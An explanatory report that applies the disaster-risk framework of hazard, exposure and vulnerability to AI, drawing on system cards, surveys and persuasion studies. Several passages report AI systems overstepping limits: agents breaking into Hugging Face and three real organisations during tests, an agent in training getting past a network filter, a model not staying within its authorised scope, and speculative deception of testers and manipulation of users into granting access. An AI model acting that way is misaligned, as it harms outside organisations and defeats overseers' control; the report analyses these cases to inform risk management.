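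The original rules for the list offer a likely explanation. *Update of the UNDRR-ISC Hazard Information Profiles* (UNDRR and International Science Council, 2025) explains that a hazard had to be able to affect a community, have a measurable place and time, and be something people could act against. The working group excluded underlying drivers of risk, such as climate change, and complex human activities that cannot be reduced to a limited set of hazards. Either exclusion could apply to AI.

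The 2025 revision also merged four tsunami profiles into one, because a tsunami has the same characteristics whether an earthquake or a volcano sets it off. By the same reasoning, phishing is the same hazard whether a person or a model writes the message. UNDRR and ISC also replaced several cyber profiles, including one on the Internet of Things (household and industrial devices connected to the internet), with profiles for kinds of attack. This works well for familiar dangers that AI makes more common, but less well for a model that acts against its operator's instructions, which has no obvious entry in the list.

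### One model, many hazards

Unlike a river, which threatens a town mainly with flooding, a general-purpose model can help with many unrelated kinds of harm. Stauffer and colleagues mention engineered pathogens, surveillance, economic crashes and armed conflict, and add that AI could also increase exposure and vulnerability. Chin distinguishes hazards in which a model succeeds at something people do not want, such as the hospital attack, from those in which it fails at something they do want, such as getting the dose right in a patient's prescription. Better models may make fewer dosing errors but more effective attacks, so a single "hazard score" for a model could stay level while the dangers it summarizes changed.

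Some hazards are unknown at release. One cause is what Hendrycks and Mazeika call "emergent functionality", in which models behave in unexpected and qualitatively different ways as they become more competent. Users also connect models to software that did not exist when the developer tested them, which adds to the unforeseen uses that worried Zanotti and colleagues.

An analyst who adds up the risks from several hazards leaves out any that nobody has listed, so the total is a minimum. A flood engineer may badly misjudge how likely a river is to flood but at least knows that the danger is water. AI developers can test for the harms they have thought of and watch for others after release, but the first evidence of a new hazard may then be an actual incident.

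### From test scores to real attacks

Developers mostly measure capability. Chin reports that leading companies' safety frameworks generally include capability assessments, and that the companies agree on covering advanced cyberattacks, advanced autonomous behaviour, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Each company compares the results with thresholds it sets itself, and a model that crosses one usually needs stronger safeguards.

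In cybersecurity, these classifications rose quickly in 2026. In February, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) treated that model as "High" as a precaution, the first time the company had launched a model at that level. On 1 September, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as "Critical", its first model at that level (*Path to Astra*, 2026).

Anthropic's judgement on biology was more mixed. In its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), it wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. The two companies use different scales, so these labels don't show which model is more dangerous.

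Cyber tests are also easier to trust than biological ones, because a tester can let a model attack a practice network from start to finish and see whether it gets in. A biological weapon needs laboratory work, where contamination, poor technique or the wrong equipment can ruin a correct plan. Asking a model questions about that work therefore tests only part of what building a weapon requires.

Hong and colleagues (2026) tested the laboratory part directly in a randomised trial with 153 novices. Of those who could use AI models, 5.2% completed the core task, compared with 6.6% of those who worked without them. Although the models do well on biology questions, they did not make novices noticeably more successful in the laboratory, so high test scores overstated the hazard for these novices and models.

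The result is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. The percentages correspond to about four successes in the AI group and five in the other, so two more in the AI group would have reversed the order. The models dated from mid-2025, so the trial cannot rule out a larger effect from newer ones. The participants were also novices, whereas Anthropic's warning concerned well-resourced groups, which may already have trained staff and need help only with the hardest steps.

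Testers measure tendency by putting a model in the same situation many times and counting how often it does something harmful. Rare behaviour is difficult to measure this way. The invented hospital model attacks once in 20 million tasks, so a test of 10,000 tasks would almost certainly find no attacks, but the model would still attack once every two years. A model might also behave better when it detects a test. Hendrycks and Mazeika list deception among their speculative hazards and warn that more intelligent systems are better able to deceive successfully.

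### Alignment training

Alignment training changes how a model behaves, for example by rewarding it for staying within its instructions. In the hospital case, it would lower the frequency of unprompted attacks. Hendrycks and Mazeika, who name power-seeking, dishonesty and harmful goals as targets of alignment research, expect it to lower severity too. That is plausible if a better-aligned model stops halfway through a harmful action and tells somebody. But the model can still write the same malicious software, so the worst possible attack is as bad as before.

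A model trained simply to do what its user wants will help criminals as readily as doctors. This training would reduce the half an attack a year that comes from the model itself, but it might increase the one attack a year that comes from criminals. Developers therefore also train models to refuse some requests.

### Refusals and filters

A refusal comes from the model itself, while a filter is a separate program that checks requests and answers. Both lower the frequency of misuse. In the hospital case, they already stop 90% of the criminals. If they stopped 99%, the model would help two people a year instead of twenty, and attacks by criminals would fall from one a year to one every ten years.

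Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend measuring reliability in "nines". A safeguard that works with probability *p* has

*k* = −log₁₀(1 − *p*)

nines, so 90% is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. Each extra nine cuts failures to a tenth. They argue that developers should keep adding nines where a single failure could be an existential catastrophe, because people cannot learn from a failure that ends humanity.

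The percentage of harmful requests that a filter blocks can understate the danger from people who keep trying. Suppose a filter blocks 99% of harmful requests and a criminal tries 100 different wordings. If each has an independent 1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. With a 99.9% filter, it is still almost 10%. Real attempts are not independent, because a criminal who finds a wording that works can reuse and share it. Developers need to know how often a determined person gets through, and they can reduce that by closing accounts after repeated attempts.

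Filters can also lower severity if they block the most damaging requests and let milder ones through. The public version of GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced cyber requests, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). A criminal might still get help with a phishing message but would be less likely to get help attacking a power grid. The model still has the underlying capability, so anyone who gets past the filter can use it in full.

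### Withholding a model

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after finding in internal tests that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). This is a problem of tendency. Withholding the model makes harm less frequent, because the public cannot set it any tasks, but does not make its worst behaviour less severe. Withholding a model also reduces exposure, as does releasing it in stages.

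A model kept from customers can still do harm while its developer tests it. In July 2026, during a cyber evaluation, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a group that tests AI systems, described the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

### Pausing training

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It paused more of its work in September, after an agent in a training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The company said it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with software tools, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent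 bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

Pausing training limits future severity because the model gains no new capabilities during the pause. It also immediately lowers the frequency of incidents like the one in September, which happened during training. Neither effect applies to the models that customers already use. The benefit may also be short-lived unless the developer uses the time to improve safeguards, since training can resume from the same point with the same faults. A pause by one company does not directly limit the capabilities of its competitors' models.

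### Three difficult cases

Suppose a developer trains a very dangerous model and locks the only copy, on a disk, in a safe so that nobody can run it. Under Chin's approach, the hazard is undiminished because the capability still exists. Under the OECD's definition, the hazard depends on whether somebody could plausibly steal the disk. If hazard combines severity and frequency, the severity is very high, the frequency is close to zero, and the analyst has to estimate the chance of a theft. A 1% chance each year would make it resemble the town's hundred-year flood, except that after one theft the thief could use the model repeatedly.

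A model kept in a safe does nothing, so its hazard is close to zero. On an empty flood plain, the river still floods but reaches nobody, so the hazard remains and the exposure is zero.

Releasing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can greatly increase the frequency of misuse, although it leaves the model's initial capability unchanged. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model on suitable computers of their own, without the developer's filters, and can retrain it to stop it refusing requests. The developer cannot take back the copies. It is clearer to count people who might misuse the model under hazard and people whom it might harm under exposure, although some would call the wider access itself an increase in exposure. If someone downloads a model to attack a hospital, the attacker counts under hazard and the patients under exposure.

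Screening of synthetic DNA is harder to classify, because whether it reduces the hazard depends on how the hazard is defined. Some companies that make DNA to order for researchers check each order for sequences from dangerous pathogens and check who the customer is. Suppose a model has helped somebody plan a biological weapon, and a company then refuses that person's order. On Chin's approach, the hazard has not changed, because the model is as capable as before and the customer as malicious. Screening only blocks the path from hazard to event. If the hazard is instead defined as the release of a pathogen, screening reduces it by making a release less frequent.

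When people are the element at risk, screening belongs under hazard, like the dam upstream of the town. Although it strengthens society's defences without changing any AI system, it does not reduce people's vulnerability as a vaccine would, by making them less likely to fall ill once a pathogen is loose. Screening also stops orders from people who planned their weapon without AI, so an assessment limited to AI would count only part of its benefit.

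## Exposure: who and what an AI system can reach

When criminals use an AI model to attack a hospital, its computers and patients are exposed, even if none of the patients has ever used a chatbot. In the river town, an analyst could determine exposure from a map, because the water reached only the houses on the flood plain. For an AI system, the analyst has to count three groups: the people who use it, the people it affects who do not use it, and the machines and institutions it can act on.

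### What user counts miss

Users are the easiest to count. According to company figures from December 2026, OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users and over 100 million paying users. Bloomberg reported the figures, and the Chinese technology site IT之家 relayed them in *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in November 2023, so this kind of exposure has grown about twelvefold in three years.

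The US Census Bureau asks a sample of businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI in any business function. From December 2025 to early May 2026, between 17% and 20% had, according to the Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). In the two weeks to 1 November 2026, 25.0% had, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a table of the survey results by the consultancy Kent Applied.

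The latest figure may be a little low. In October the bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in its question to comply with an executive order (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). "Do not know" answers then rose from 9.6% to 13.9%, though nobody has shown that the new name caused the rise (IBTimes UK, *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*).

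Other surveys give much higher shares. About 55% of American workers have used AI for at least one of 11 tasks at work, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026). Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI* and found that 69% of firms use AI. Firm size probably explains part of the gap. In Willison's chart of the census data, 40.7% of businesses with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 21.1% of those with five to nine. The census share counts every business equally, whatever its size, so it understates how many people work somewhere that uses AI. These shares also don't measure how heavily people use AI. More than two thirds of the executives used it regularly, but their use averaged only 1.5 hours a week.

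Counts of users and firms leave out the people affected by AI that someone else uses. In the two weeks to 4 October, 27.6% of US health care and social assistance businesses used AI, slightly more than the 24.6% of all businesses that did. One of these businesses might be a doctor with 2,000 patients, and another a hospital group with 2 million. If the doctor starts using AI to read scans, the number of users rises by one, but 2,000 patients are exposed to its mistakes. Those patients did not choose the software and may not know about it.

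User counts are also a poor measure of which machines and institutions an AI system can act on. The Russian news article *Число пользователей с платной подпиской на ChatGPT превысило 100 млн* (Sostav, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave its December figures at a press briefing about wider access to Dots, an agent that carries out tasks through a computer and connected apps. Someone who uses Dots only to track prices and someone who connects it to her employer's files each count as one user, but a mistake in the second case could affect every customer in those files.

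The three groups overlap. If an assessment already includes the injuries to a hospital's patients, it should add only the cost of repairing or replacing the hospital's computers.

### Cutting an office agent's access

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, offer a way to describe what an AI system can act on. Their subject is loss of control, which in most definitions means that people can no longer effectively direct an AI system or intervene in what it does. Because researchers do not yet understand well which capabilities and tendencies lead to this, they concentrate on three things outside the model:

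- Deployment context is the job the system is meant to do and the particular environment in which it does it.
- Affordances are the resources and opportunities the environment gives it for affecting the world, such as an email account or a web browser.
- Permissions are what it may do with those affordances, such as reading messages but not sending them.

Suppose a property company with 12,000 tenants wants an AI agent to check and pay repair invoices. Someone in a hurry gives the agent the office manager's account. The company then cuts the agent's access in five steps.

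| Step | What the agent can still reach |
|---|---|
| Start with the office manager's account | Tenants' files, the web, anyone with an email address, 2 million in the bank, and the heating and door locks in every building |
| 1. Disconnect the building controls | Tenants' files, the web, email and the bank account |
| 2. Remove the web browser and outgoing email | Tenants' files, incoming invoices and the bank account |
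| 3. Close every file except invoices and repair orders | Invoices, repair orders and the bank account |
| 4. Allow at most 20 payments a day, of up to 1,000 each, and only to known contractors | Invoices, repair orders and 20,000 a day |
| 5. Require a person to approve each payment | The same as after step 4 |

The first two steps remove affordances and the other three restrict permissions. None of them changes the model, so it is as likely to make a mistake as before. But after the fourth step, the agent can no longer read the tenants' files or lock anyone out, and the most it could pay out wrongly in a day has fallen by 99%. In the disaster formula, these four steps reduce exposure. The fifth reduces the hazard instead, because the agent can still reach the same money and the approval only makes wrong payments less frequent.

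Stix and colleagues recommend first asking whether the task needs each affordance, then working out every action it would make possible and what could go wrong. For permissions, they apply the principle of least privilege, an established rule in computer security that a program should have only the access its task requires. Following this rule can leave more work for employees. The property company's agent, for example, can no longer email a contractor about an unclear invoice, so an employee has to do it.

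Access also tends to expand again after it has been restricted. Stix and colleagues warn that highly advanced systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting more. Even without manipulation, if the agent reports that it cannot check an invoice without seeing a tenant's file, a busy clerk may restore its access to all 12,000 files.

A list of permissions does not identify the people and services that depend on how the agent uses them. If the agent wrongly rejects a heating engineer's invoices, the engineer may stop coming, leaving tenants without heating even though the agent cannot open their files. With the same permissions, the agent could do more damage in a hospital's purchasing office, where an unpaid bill might delay an insulin delivery. This is why Stix and colleagues treat deployment context separately. They advise organisations to decide whether a setting is high-stakes,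 as critical infrastructure, military work and AI research can be, and to look for failures that could spread between connected systems.

### Organisations exposed by mistake

Cutting an AI system's access protects people only if its operators know what it can actually reach. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). The models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and one that Anthropic used only internally. A malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems.

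The internal model had no public users, so a user count would have put its exposure at or near zero. An assessment based on the test plan would also have underestimated exposure if it assumed that the model could reach only practice targets. This mistake is especially serious in cyber tests, because testers deliberately increase the hazard by encouraging dangerous behaviour, so safety depends on keeping real organisations out of the model's reach.

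The models broke into three organisations, but the exposed group also includes any organisation they could have reached and happened to leave alone, just as a house on a flood plain is exposed even in a dry year. That group may have been much larger. Whether an organisation was a customer of the AI developer made no difference to its exposure, either in Anthropic's case or when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

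Anthropic later halted external cyber evaluations (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). Stopping a test ends the exposure it creates, but the developer learns less about what its models can do. Testing on an isolated network would avoid that loss, provided somebody checks the isolation first.

### Staged release

A developer can also limit exposure by releasing a system to a small group first. Zanotti and colleagues consider this promising for general-purpose systems, whose effects nobody can fully predict. The developer can gather evidence while few people are exposed, and can still intervene easily if something goes wrong. But Zanotti and colleagues doubt how far this can work, because some harms may emerge only when a system is very widely used. A larger trial gives better evidence of those harms but exposes more people to them.

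A small trial can miss a harm because it is rare. Suppose a chatbot's advice seriously injures one user in 100,000 each week. A one-week trial with 1,000 users has about a 1% chance of producing at least one case. The developer would need about 300,000 users for a 95% chance. If the chatbot had as many users as ChatGPT, its advice would injure 12,000 people a week. Developers can catch more rare harms by making trials larger or longer, and by checking carefully whether the chatbot contributed to an injury.

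Other harms happen only when a great many people use a system. If 50 million people write job applications with the same chatbot, employers might find the applications so alike that they stop reading them and hire people they already know. This would hurt applicants without connections, including those who had never used the chatbot. A trial with 1,000 users could run for ten years without revealing this harm, because employers would hardly notice so few similar applications.

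The first users may also differ from later ones. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 to a limited set of organisations, and said that ChatGPT subscribers would get it over the following days. An organisation with its own security staff is likely to cope better with a fault than a teenager at home. A few days may be enough to find a common fault, but not to learn whether people come to depend on the model in unhealthy ways. A release stage with few users can still affect many people, because if one of those users is a bank, its millions of customers may be exposed from the first day.

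### Restricting functions, ages and settings

OpenAI limited Astra's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). This mainly reduces the hazard, because fewer people can misuse the model. A hospital's computers are still just as easy to reach. The restriction would also reduce exposure if the testers could use these capabilities only on networks they owned.

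Zanotti and colleagues note that age limits reduce exposure, at least in principle. They can cut harm by a larger share than they cut users, because they exclude the most vulnerable people. If a companion chatbot has 9 million adult users and 1 million children, and harms one adult in 1,000 and five children in 1,000, it harms 9,000 adults and 5,000 children. Excluding the children removes 10% of the users and 36% of the harm. If half the children get round the age check, harm falls by only 18%. The limit also doesn't protect a child whose classmates use the chatbot to write cruel messages about him.

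Keeping AI out of critical systems is harder to classify. Zanotti and colleagues discuss limits on language models in medical diagnosis as a way to reduce hazard, yet they count closing a damaged bridge as reducing exposure. Both measures keep people away from a danger without removing it, since the closed bridge is still weak and the language model still makes mistakes, though no patient's diagnosis depends on them. Such limits therefore seem better described as reducing exposure when a general-purpose model remains in use elsewhere, and as reducing hazard when a government withdraws a diagnostic product altogether.

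Such limits may be hard to keep. Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic pressure to bring AI into more high-stakes settings with wider access, and think society will probably end up in a "state of vulnerability" unless it manages this pressure strategically. Even if a power station keeps AI out of its control room, someone outside could still use a model to attack the station's computers.

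### When monitoring reduces exposure

Hendrycks and Mazeika pair monitoring with exposure. Whether that is right depends on what happens after the monitor detects a problem. The property company could use one in several ways:

| What the monitor detects | What happens next | Term affected |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has been misreading invoices since this morning's update | Staff stop giving it invoices until someone fixes it | Exposure |
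| The agent is about to pay a fake invoice | The software blocks the payment | Hazard |
| The agent has paid a fake invoice | The bank freezes the money and returns it | Coping capacity |

Only the first case resembles a flood warning that persuades people to leave. The agent is still faulty, but staff have moved the company's invoices out of its reach. In the second case, the invoice stays where it is, but the harmful event does not happen. In the third, the event has already happened, and the alarm helps the company recover. Monitoring before release often reduces the hazard too, because a developer who finds a hidden function in a model can retrain it or decide not to sell it.

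The pairing with exposure works best for operators and users, who can stop using the system when warned. It works less well for people exposed through somebody else's use. A patient cannot avoid a faulty scan reader if she doesn't know her doctor uses one, and the warning usually goes to the doctor.

The same monitor can have all three effects at different times, so an analyst cannot give monitoring a single score under exposure and must score each effect under its own term.

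### If everyone is exposed

Some AI hazards may reach everybody. The greenhouse gases from AI affect people everywhere, and the most severe category of loss of control in Stix and colleagues' classification includes human extinction. If everyone is equally exposed, differences in how much people suffer must come from vulnerability or coping capacity. Exposure still belongs in the calculation because the size of the loss depends on how many people there are, but moving people elsewhere would not reduce their exposure.

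For most hazards, though, the degree of exposure varies widely. One town might use AI only to draft letters, while its neighbour uses the same model to run its water supply, traffic lights and emergency calls. Both towns are exposed if the model fails, but the second could lose its water supply, while the first would only have to draft letters without AI. Exposure also varies within a single industry. According to Kent Applied's analysis, American nursing and residential care facilities use AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient care.

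Exposure also depends on timing. Suppose 500 hospitals are due to receive a new version of an AI system that calculates drug doses, and the new version has a fault that takes two weeks to show. If every hospital installs it on the same day, patients in all 500 are at risk for two weeks. If 50 hospitals install it each week, only 100 have it when the fault appears, and the other 400 can cancel. Staggering the installations would not help if the fault took eleven weeks to show, because every hospital would already have the new version.

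## Vulnerability: why the same AI hazard harms some more than others

In a hypothetical example, two hospitals use the same computer system. Criminals who use an AI model to write malicious software can reach both over the internet, and they attack each hospital ten times a year. The first hospital installs security updates promptly and keeps paper copies of its drug charts. The second is a year behind with its updates and keeps everything on its computers. The hazard and the exposure are the same, so any difference in harm comes from vulnerability.

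| | Attacks a year | Share that get in | Treatments cancelled each time | Expected cancellations a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updated software, paper charts | 10 | 10% | 200 | 200 |
| Old software, no paper charts | 10 | 50% | 1,000 | 5,000 |

If the second hospital could afford only one improvement, either updates or paper charts would bring its total down to 1,000. Paper charts would also help in a power cut, while updates work only against attacks that use the flaws they fix.

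Missing updates are a technical vulnerability. Patients also differ in personal vulnerability. Somebody on dialysis is soon in danger if treatment stops, whereas somebody waiting for a hearing test can come back next month. Institutional vulnerability comes from how an organisation works. The second hospital may be behind on updates because nobody has the job of installing them, or because managers won't let the scanners stop for an afternoon. New software would then help only until it was also a year out of date. Liu and colleagues would class the missing updates as a passive vulnerability, meaning one caused by a failure to act.

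### A survey of 272 experts

Figures like these are hard to get for a whole economy. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) instead asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 kinds of AI risk, including fraud, loss of privacy, unemployment and AI-designed weapons.

The researchers emailed people from a database of conference attendees, authors and professional contacts, and asked participants to nominate colleagues. They also opened a public application form and approached professional networks. Experts needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions. Of the 826 people the team invited by email or through a colleague, 163 took part.

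The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's ratings and reasons, and can then change their answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion, or comparable damage to things like democracy and privacy. They did this once on the assumption that governments and companies carry on as they are, and once assuming "pragmatic" and cost-effective countermeasures. These five risks had the highest average severity:

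| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, no new measures | Chance with pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception and self-copying | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Races between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

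Without new measures, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With them, five stayed above 10%: three from the table, environmental harm, and unemployment and inequality. These numbers are less alarming than they look because the financial threshold means an expert could count an expensive wave of cybercrime as catastrophic even if nobody died.

The experts then rated how vulnerable seven kinds of actor were to each risk, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). AI users and "affected stakeholders" (people whom AI decisions affect indirectly) had median ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk. Developers of general-purpose systems and developers of specialised ones mostly got 3 or 4, because they face lawsuits, regulation and damage to their reputations. Companies that supply computing power and data got 2 for most risks, but higher ratings for a few, including cyberattacks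 and environmental harm. The other two kinds were organisations that deploy AI and bodies that govern it.

Information, finance and national security were rated the most vulnerable of 14 sectors. The information sector, which covers publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data processing, had its highest ratings for disinformation and loss of privacy. Finance rated high for fraud, attacks on AI systems and system failures, and national security for weapons, cyberattacks and dangerous capabilities. Health care had a median rating of 4 for loss of privacy, discrimination and overreliance on AI. Hotels and restaurants, farming and manufacturing, and the arts were mostly rated 2 or 3.

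Experts agreed most when they rated vulnerability highest. Saeri and colleagues counted a rating as a consensus if at least 90% of experts were within a point of the median and more than 60% chose the median itself. For actors, 81% of the "extremely vulnerable" ratings met this standard, compared with 14% of the "moderately vulnerable" ones. The scale may explain part of the difference, because experts who would have given a rating above 5, the maximum, could not.

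### What the ratings leave out

The study's website, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, splits vulnerability into two components, exposure and sensitivity. Exposure is how much an actor's people, operations and assets interact with or depend on AI systems. Sensitivity is how much harm the actor would suffer, directly or indirectly, if the hazard occurred. Only sensitivity corresponds to vulnerability in the disaster-risk formula, so an analyst who put these vulnerability ratings into the formula would count exposure twice.

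Suppose one bank uses an AI system for 2 million accounts and another uses the same system for 1 million, and a failure would cost both the same amount per account. The first bank's risk is twice as large. If its vulnerability score is already doubled because of the extra accounts, multiplying that score by exposure makes its risk look four times as large. Saeri and colleagues avoid this mistake because they don't multiply their ratings. A combined rating is also a reasonable way to judge who is likely to suffer most.

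But it doesn't show why a sector has a low score. Saeri and colleagues note that lower-rated sectors use less AI. A hotel chain might score low because it uses little AI, even if one AI failure would ruin it. If the chain handed all its bookings to an AI system, its rating should rise even though the business would be no more fragile. The definition also fits some victims badly. A hospital that uses no AI hardly interacts with AI systems, but criminals can still use AI to attack it.

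The ratings can be used to rank groups but not to calculate a loss, because a 4 on the five-point scale does not mean twice the harm of a 2. "Affected stakeholders" covers almost everybody, so the group's median doesn't distinguish the dialysis patient from the person waiting for a hearing test. Saeri and colleagues also didn't ask which countermeasures work. They deliberately left "pragmatic" measures vague, so the experts may have had quite different policies in mind.

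The panel may also lean towards pessimism. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than their colleagues, and specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. About 79% of the sample came from Europe or North America. This is a weakness in a study of who is vulnerable, because clinics and banks elsewhere may have older software and fewer staff to maintain it.

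### The most vulnerable and the most responsible

Saeri and colleagues also asked who should deal with each risk, taking into account each actor's obligation, ability and part in causing the harm. Governance bodies and developers of general-purpose AI received responsibility ratings of 4 or 5 for most risks. Users and affected people, the most vulnerable groups, received at most 3.

Saeri and colleagues point out that this gap is normal. Airline passengers die in crashes, but manufacturers and regulators are responsible for preventing them. Aviation has compulsory standards, inspections and liability to make sure they do. For AI, such arrangements are new or missing, and a developer that slows down to add safeguards bears the cost while others get most of the benefit.

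One participant objected that users should bear more responsibility than developers. By this argument, if the law blamed knife makers for stabbings, they would make only blunt knives, and attackers would switch to clubs. The argument is fair when someone deliberately misuses a model, but weaker when software harms a patient who didn't choose it and doesn't use it.

The patient cannot retrain the model or install the hospital's updates, so other people control the hazard and most of her vulnerability to it.

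### Vulnerability to persuasion

Vulnerability is always relative to a particular hazard. Software updates and paper charts don't make people harder to persuade, so a hospital with perfect software could still lose a large sum if someone talked its finance director into making a fraudulent payment.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. The human persuaders included ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, world-championship debaters and professional canvassers. The experts could prepare and competed for cash bonuses. Participants typed messages to a persuader, and the researchers compared their views afterwards with those of a control group.

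In the first two experiments, AI moved opinions by 13.9 percentage points on average, 6.0 points more than the debaters did in the first experiment. In the third, it moved them 5.9 points more than the canvassers did. Of the people who initially opposed the persuader's position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of human persuaders.

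In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised the average gift by about 21p and the canvassers by about 7p.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it wrote. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' messages were 54 words and took a minute and a half. An ordinary AI conversation contained about 37 checkable claims. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, that number fell to about 12, and the AI did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

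Some people were more susceptible than others, but the differences were modest. AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. The lead appeared in 45 of 49 subgroups, so susceptibility was widespread. Participants were also poor at recognizing falsehoods. The correlation between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and participants' feeling that the persuader had lied was only 0.05.

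At a follow-up five to ten months later, AI's effect on participants' opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. One conversation therefore does little lasting damage to someone's opinions, though repeated conversations might do more. A person may still vote or send money to a fraudster before the effect fades.

The results come from people who volunteered for paid online studies and spent a median of 14 minutes in conversation. Someone who deletes messages from strangers may be just as persuadable but is less exposed. The experiments also measured persuasion rather than harm, and a donation to Save the Children does not harm society. They are evidence about vulnerability to fraud or propaganda only if the same techniques work in fraud or propaganda.

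Restricting the largest models would not remove this hazard. An earlier study in *Science*, with nearly 77,000 British participants, found that developers can tune very small, widely available models to be as persuasive as huge commercial ones, according to the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025).

### Apollo Research's "state of vulnerability"

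Stix and colleagues use "vulnerability" to describe the condition of a whole society. In their "state of vulnerability", a sufficiently capable AI system has, or could get without human help, enough resources and access to cause loss of control as soon as something goes wrong. They compare this state to a bomb that needs only a spark.

A society could get there through its own decisions, for example by connecting AI to the power grid because a rival country has done so. An AI system could also bring this about by exploiting a security flaw to gain access nobody meant to give it. The trigger is a malfunction. This may be either misalignment, where the system pursues goals its makers did not intend, or what Stix and colleagues call a "pure malfunction", an error with no wrong goal behind it. In their example, early GPT models explained the word "distribute" when a user asked what a strange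 string of characters meant.

They argue that solving alignment would not be enough, because nobody can prove in advance that a system will never suffer a pure malfunction. They conclude that most paths out of a state of vulnerability eventually lead to loss of control, and that society would have to hold off the danger indefinitely with testing, monitoring, limits on what AI can do, and emergency plans.

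Even if nobody can rule out a disastrous malfunction, it isn't certain to happen eventually. That depends on how the risk changes over time. If the chance stays at 1% a year, the chance of at least one such malfunction in a century is about 63%, and it keeps rising towards certainty. If better safeguards halve the yearly chance every year, starting from 1%, the chance of one ever happening stays below 2%. Stix and colleagues have reason to doubt such steady improvement, since they expect commercial pressure to give more capable systems wider access. But this forecast about institutions could be wrong.

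Whether their term describes vulnerability or exposure depends on which part of it is under discussion. Suppose a water company lets an AI system run its pumps:

| Part of the situation | Term in the formula |
|---|---|
| What the system is capable of, and how often it malfunctions | Hazard |
| The company has given it control of the pumps | Exposure |
| A security flaw would let it take over the chemical dosing too | Vulnerability |
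| Nobody can work the pumps by hand | Vulnerability |

Most of what Stix and colleagues describe is access, which is exposure. The security flaws that would let a system widen its own access are part of vulnerability. Vulnerability also affects how much access is "enough" to cause a disaster, since control of the pumps is far less dangerous if engineers can switch to manual operation within minutes. An analyst who put the whole state of vulnerability under one term of the formula would miss that the company has several remedies. It could remove the AI system's control of the pumps, repair the flaw, or train its engineers.

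### Finding and repairing software flaws

AI can help defenders search software for flaws, write fixes and test them, but a hospital is no less vulnerable until somebody installs the fix. In May 2017 the WannaCry attack disrupted hospitals across England, two months after Microsoft released an update for the flaw that the attack exploited.

An update can even help attackers, who compare the new version with the old one to see what the maker repaired. Suppose they need 30 days to turn that knowledge into an attack, and a hospital takes 60 days to install the update. The hospital is then open to attack for 30 days. If AI lets the attackers finish in 2 days, that period grows to 58 days. If the hospital then uses AI to test updates faster and installs them within 10 days, the period shrinks to 8 days. AI has both increased the hazard and reduced the vulnerability, and the result depends on who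 adopts it faster.

Hospitals own scanners and pumps whose makers no longer issue updates. Finding more flaws in these machines doesn't help unless somebody replaces the machines or disconnects them from the network. Disconnecting them would reduce exposure rather than vulnerability.

### Making AI systems harder to fool

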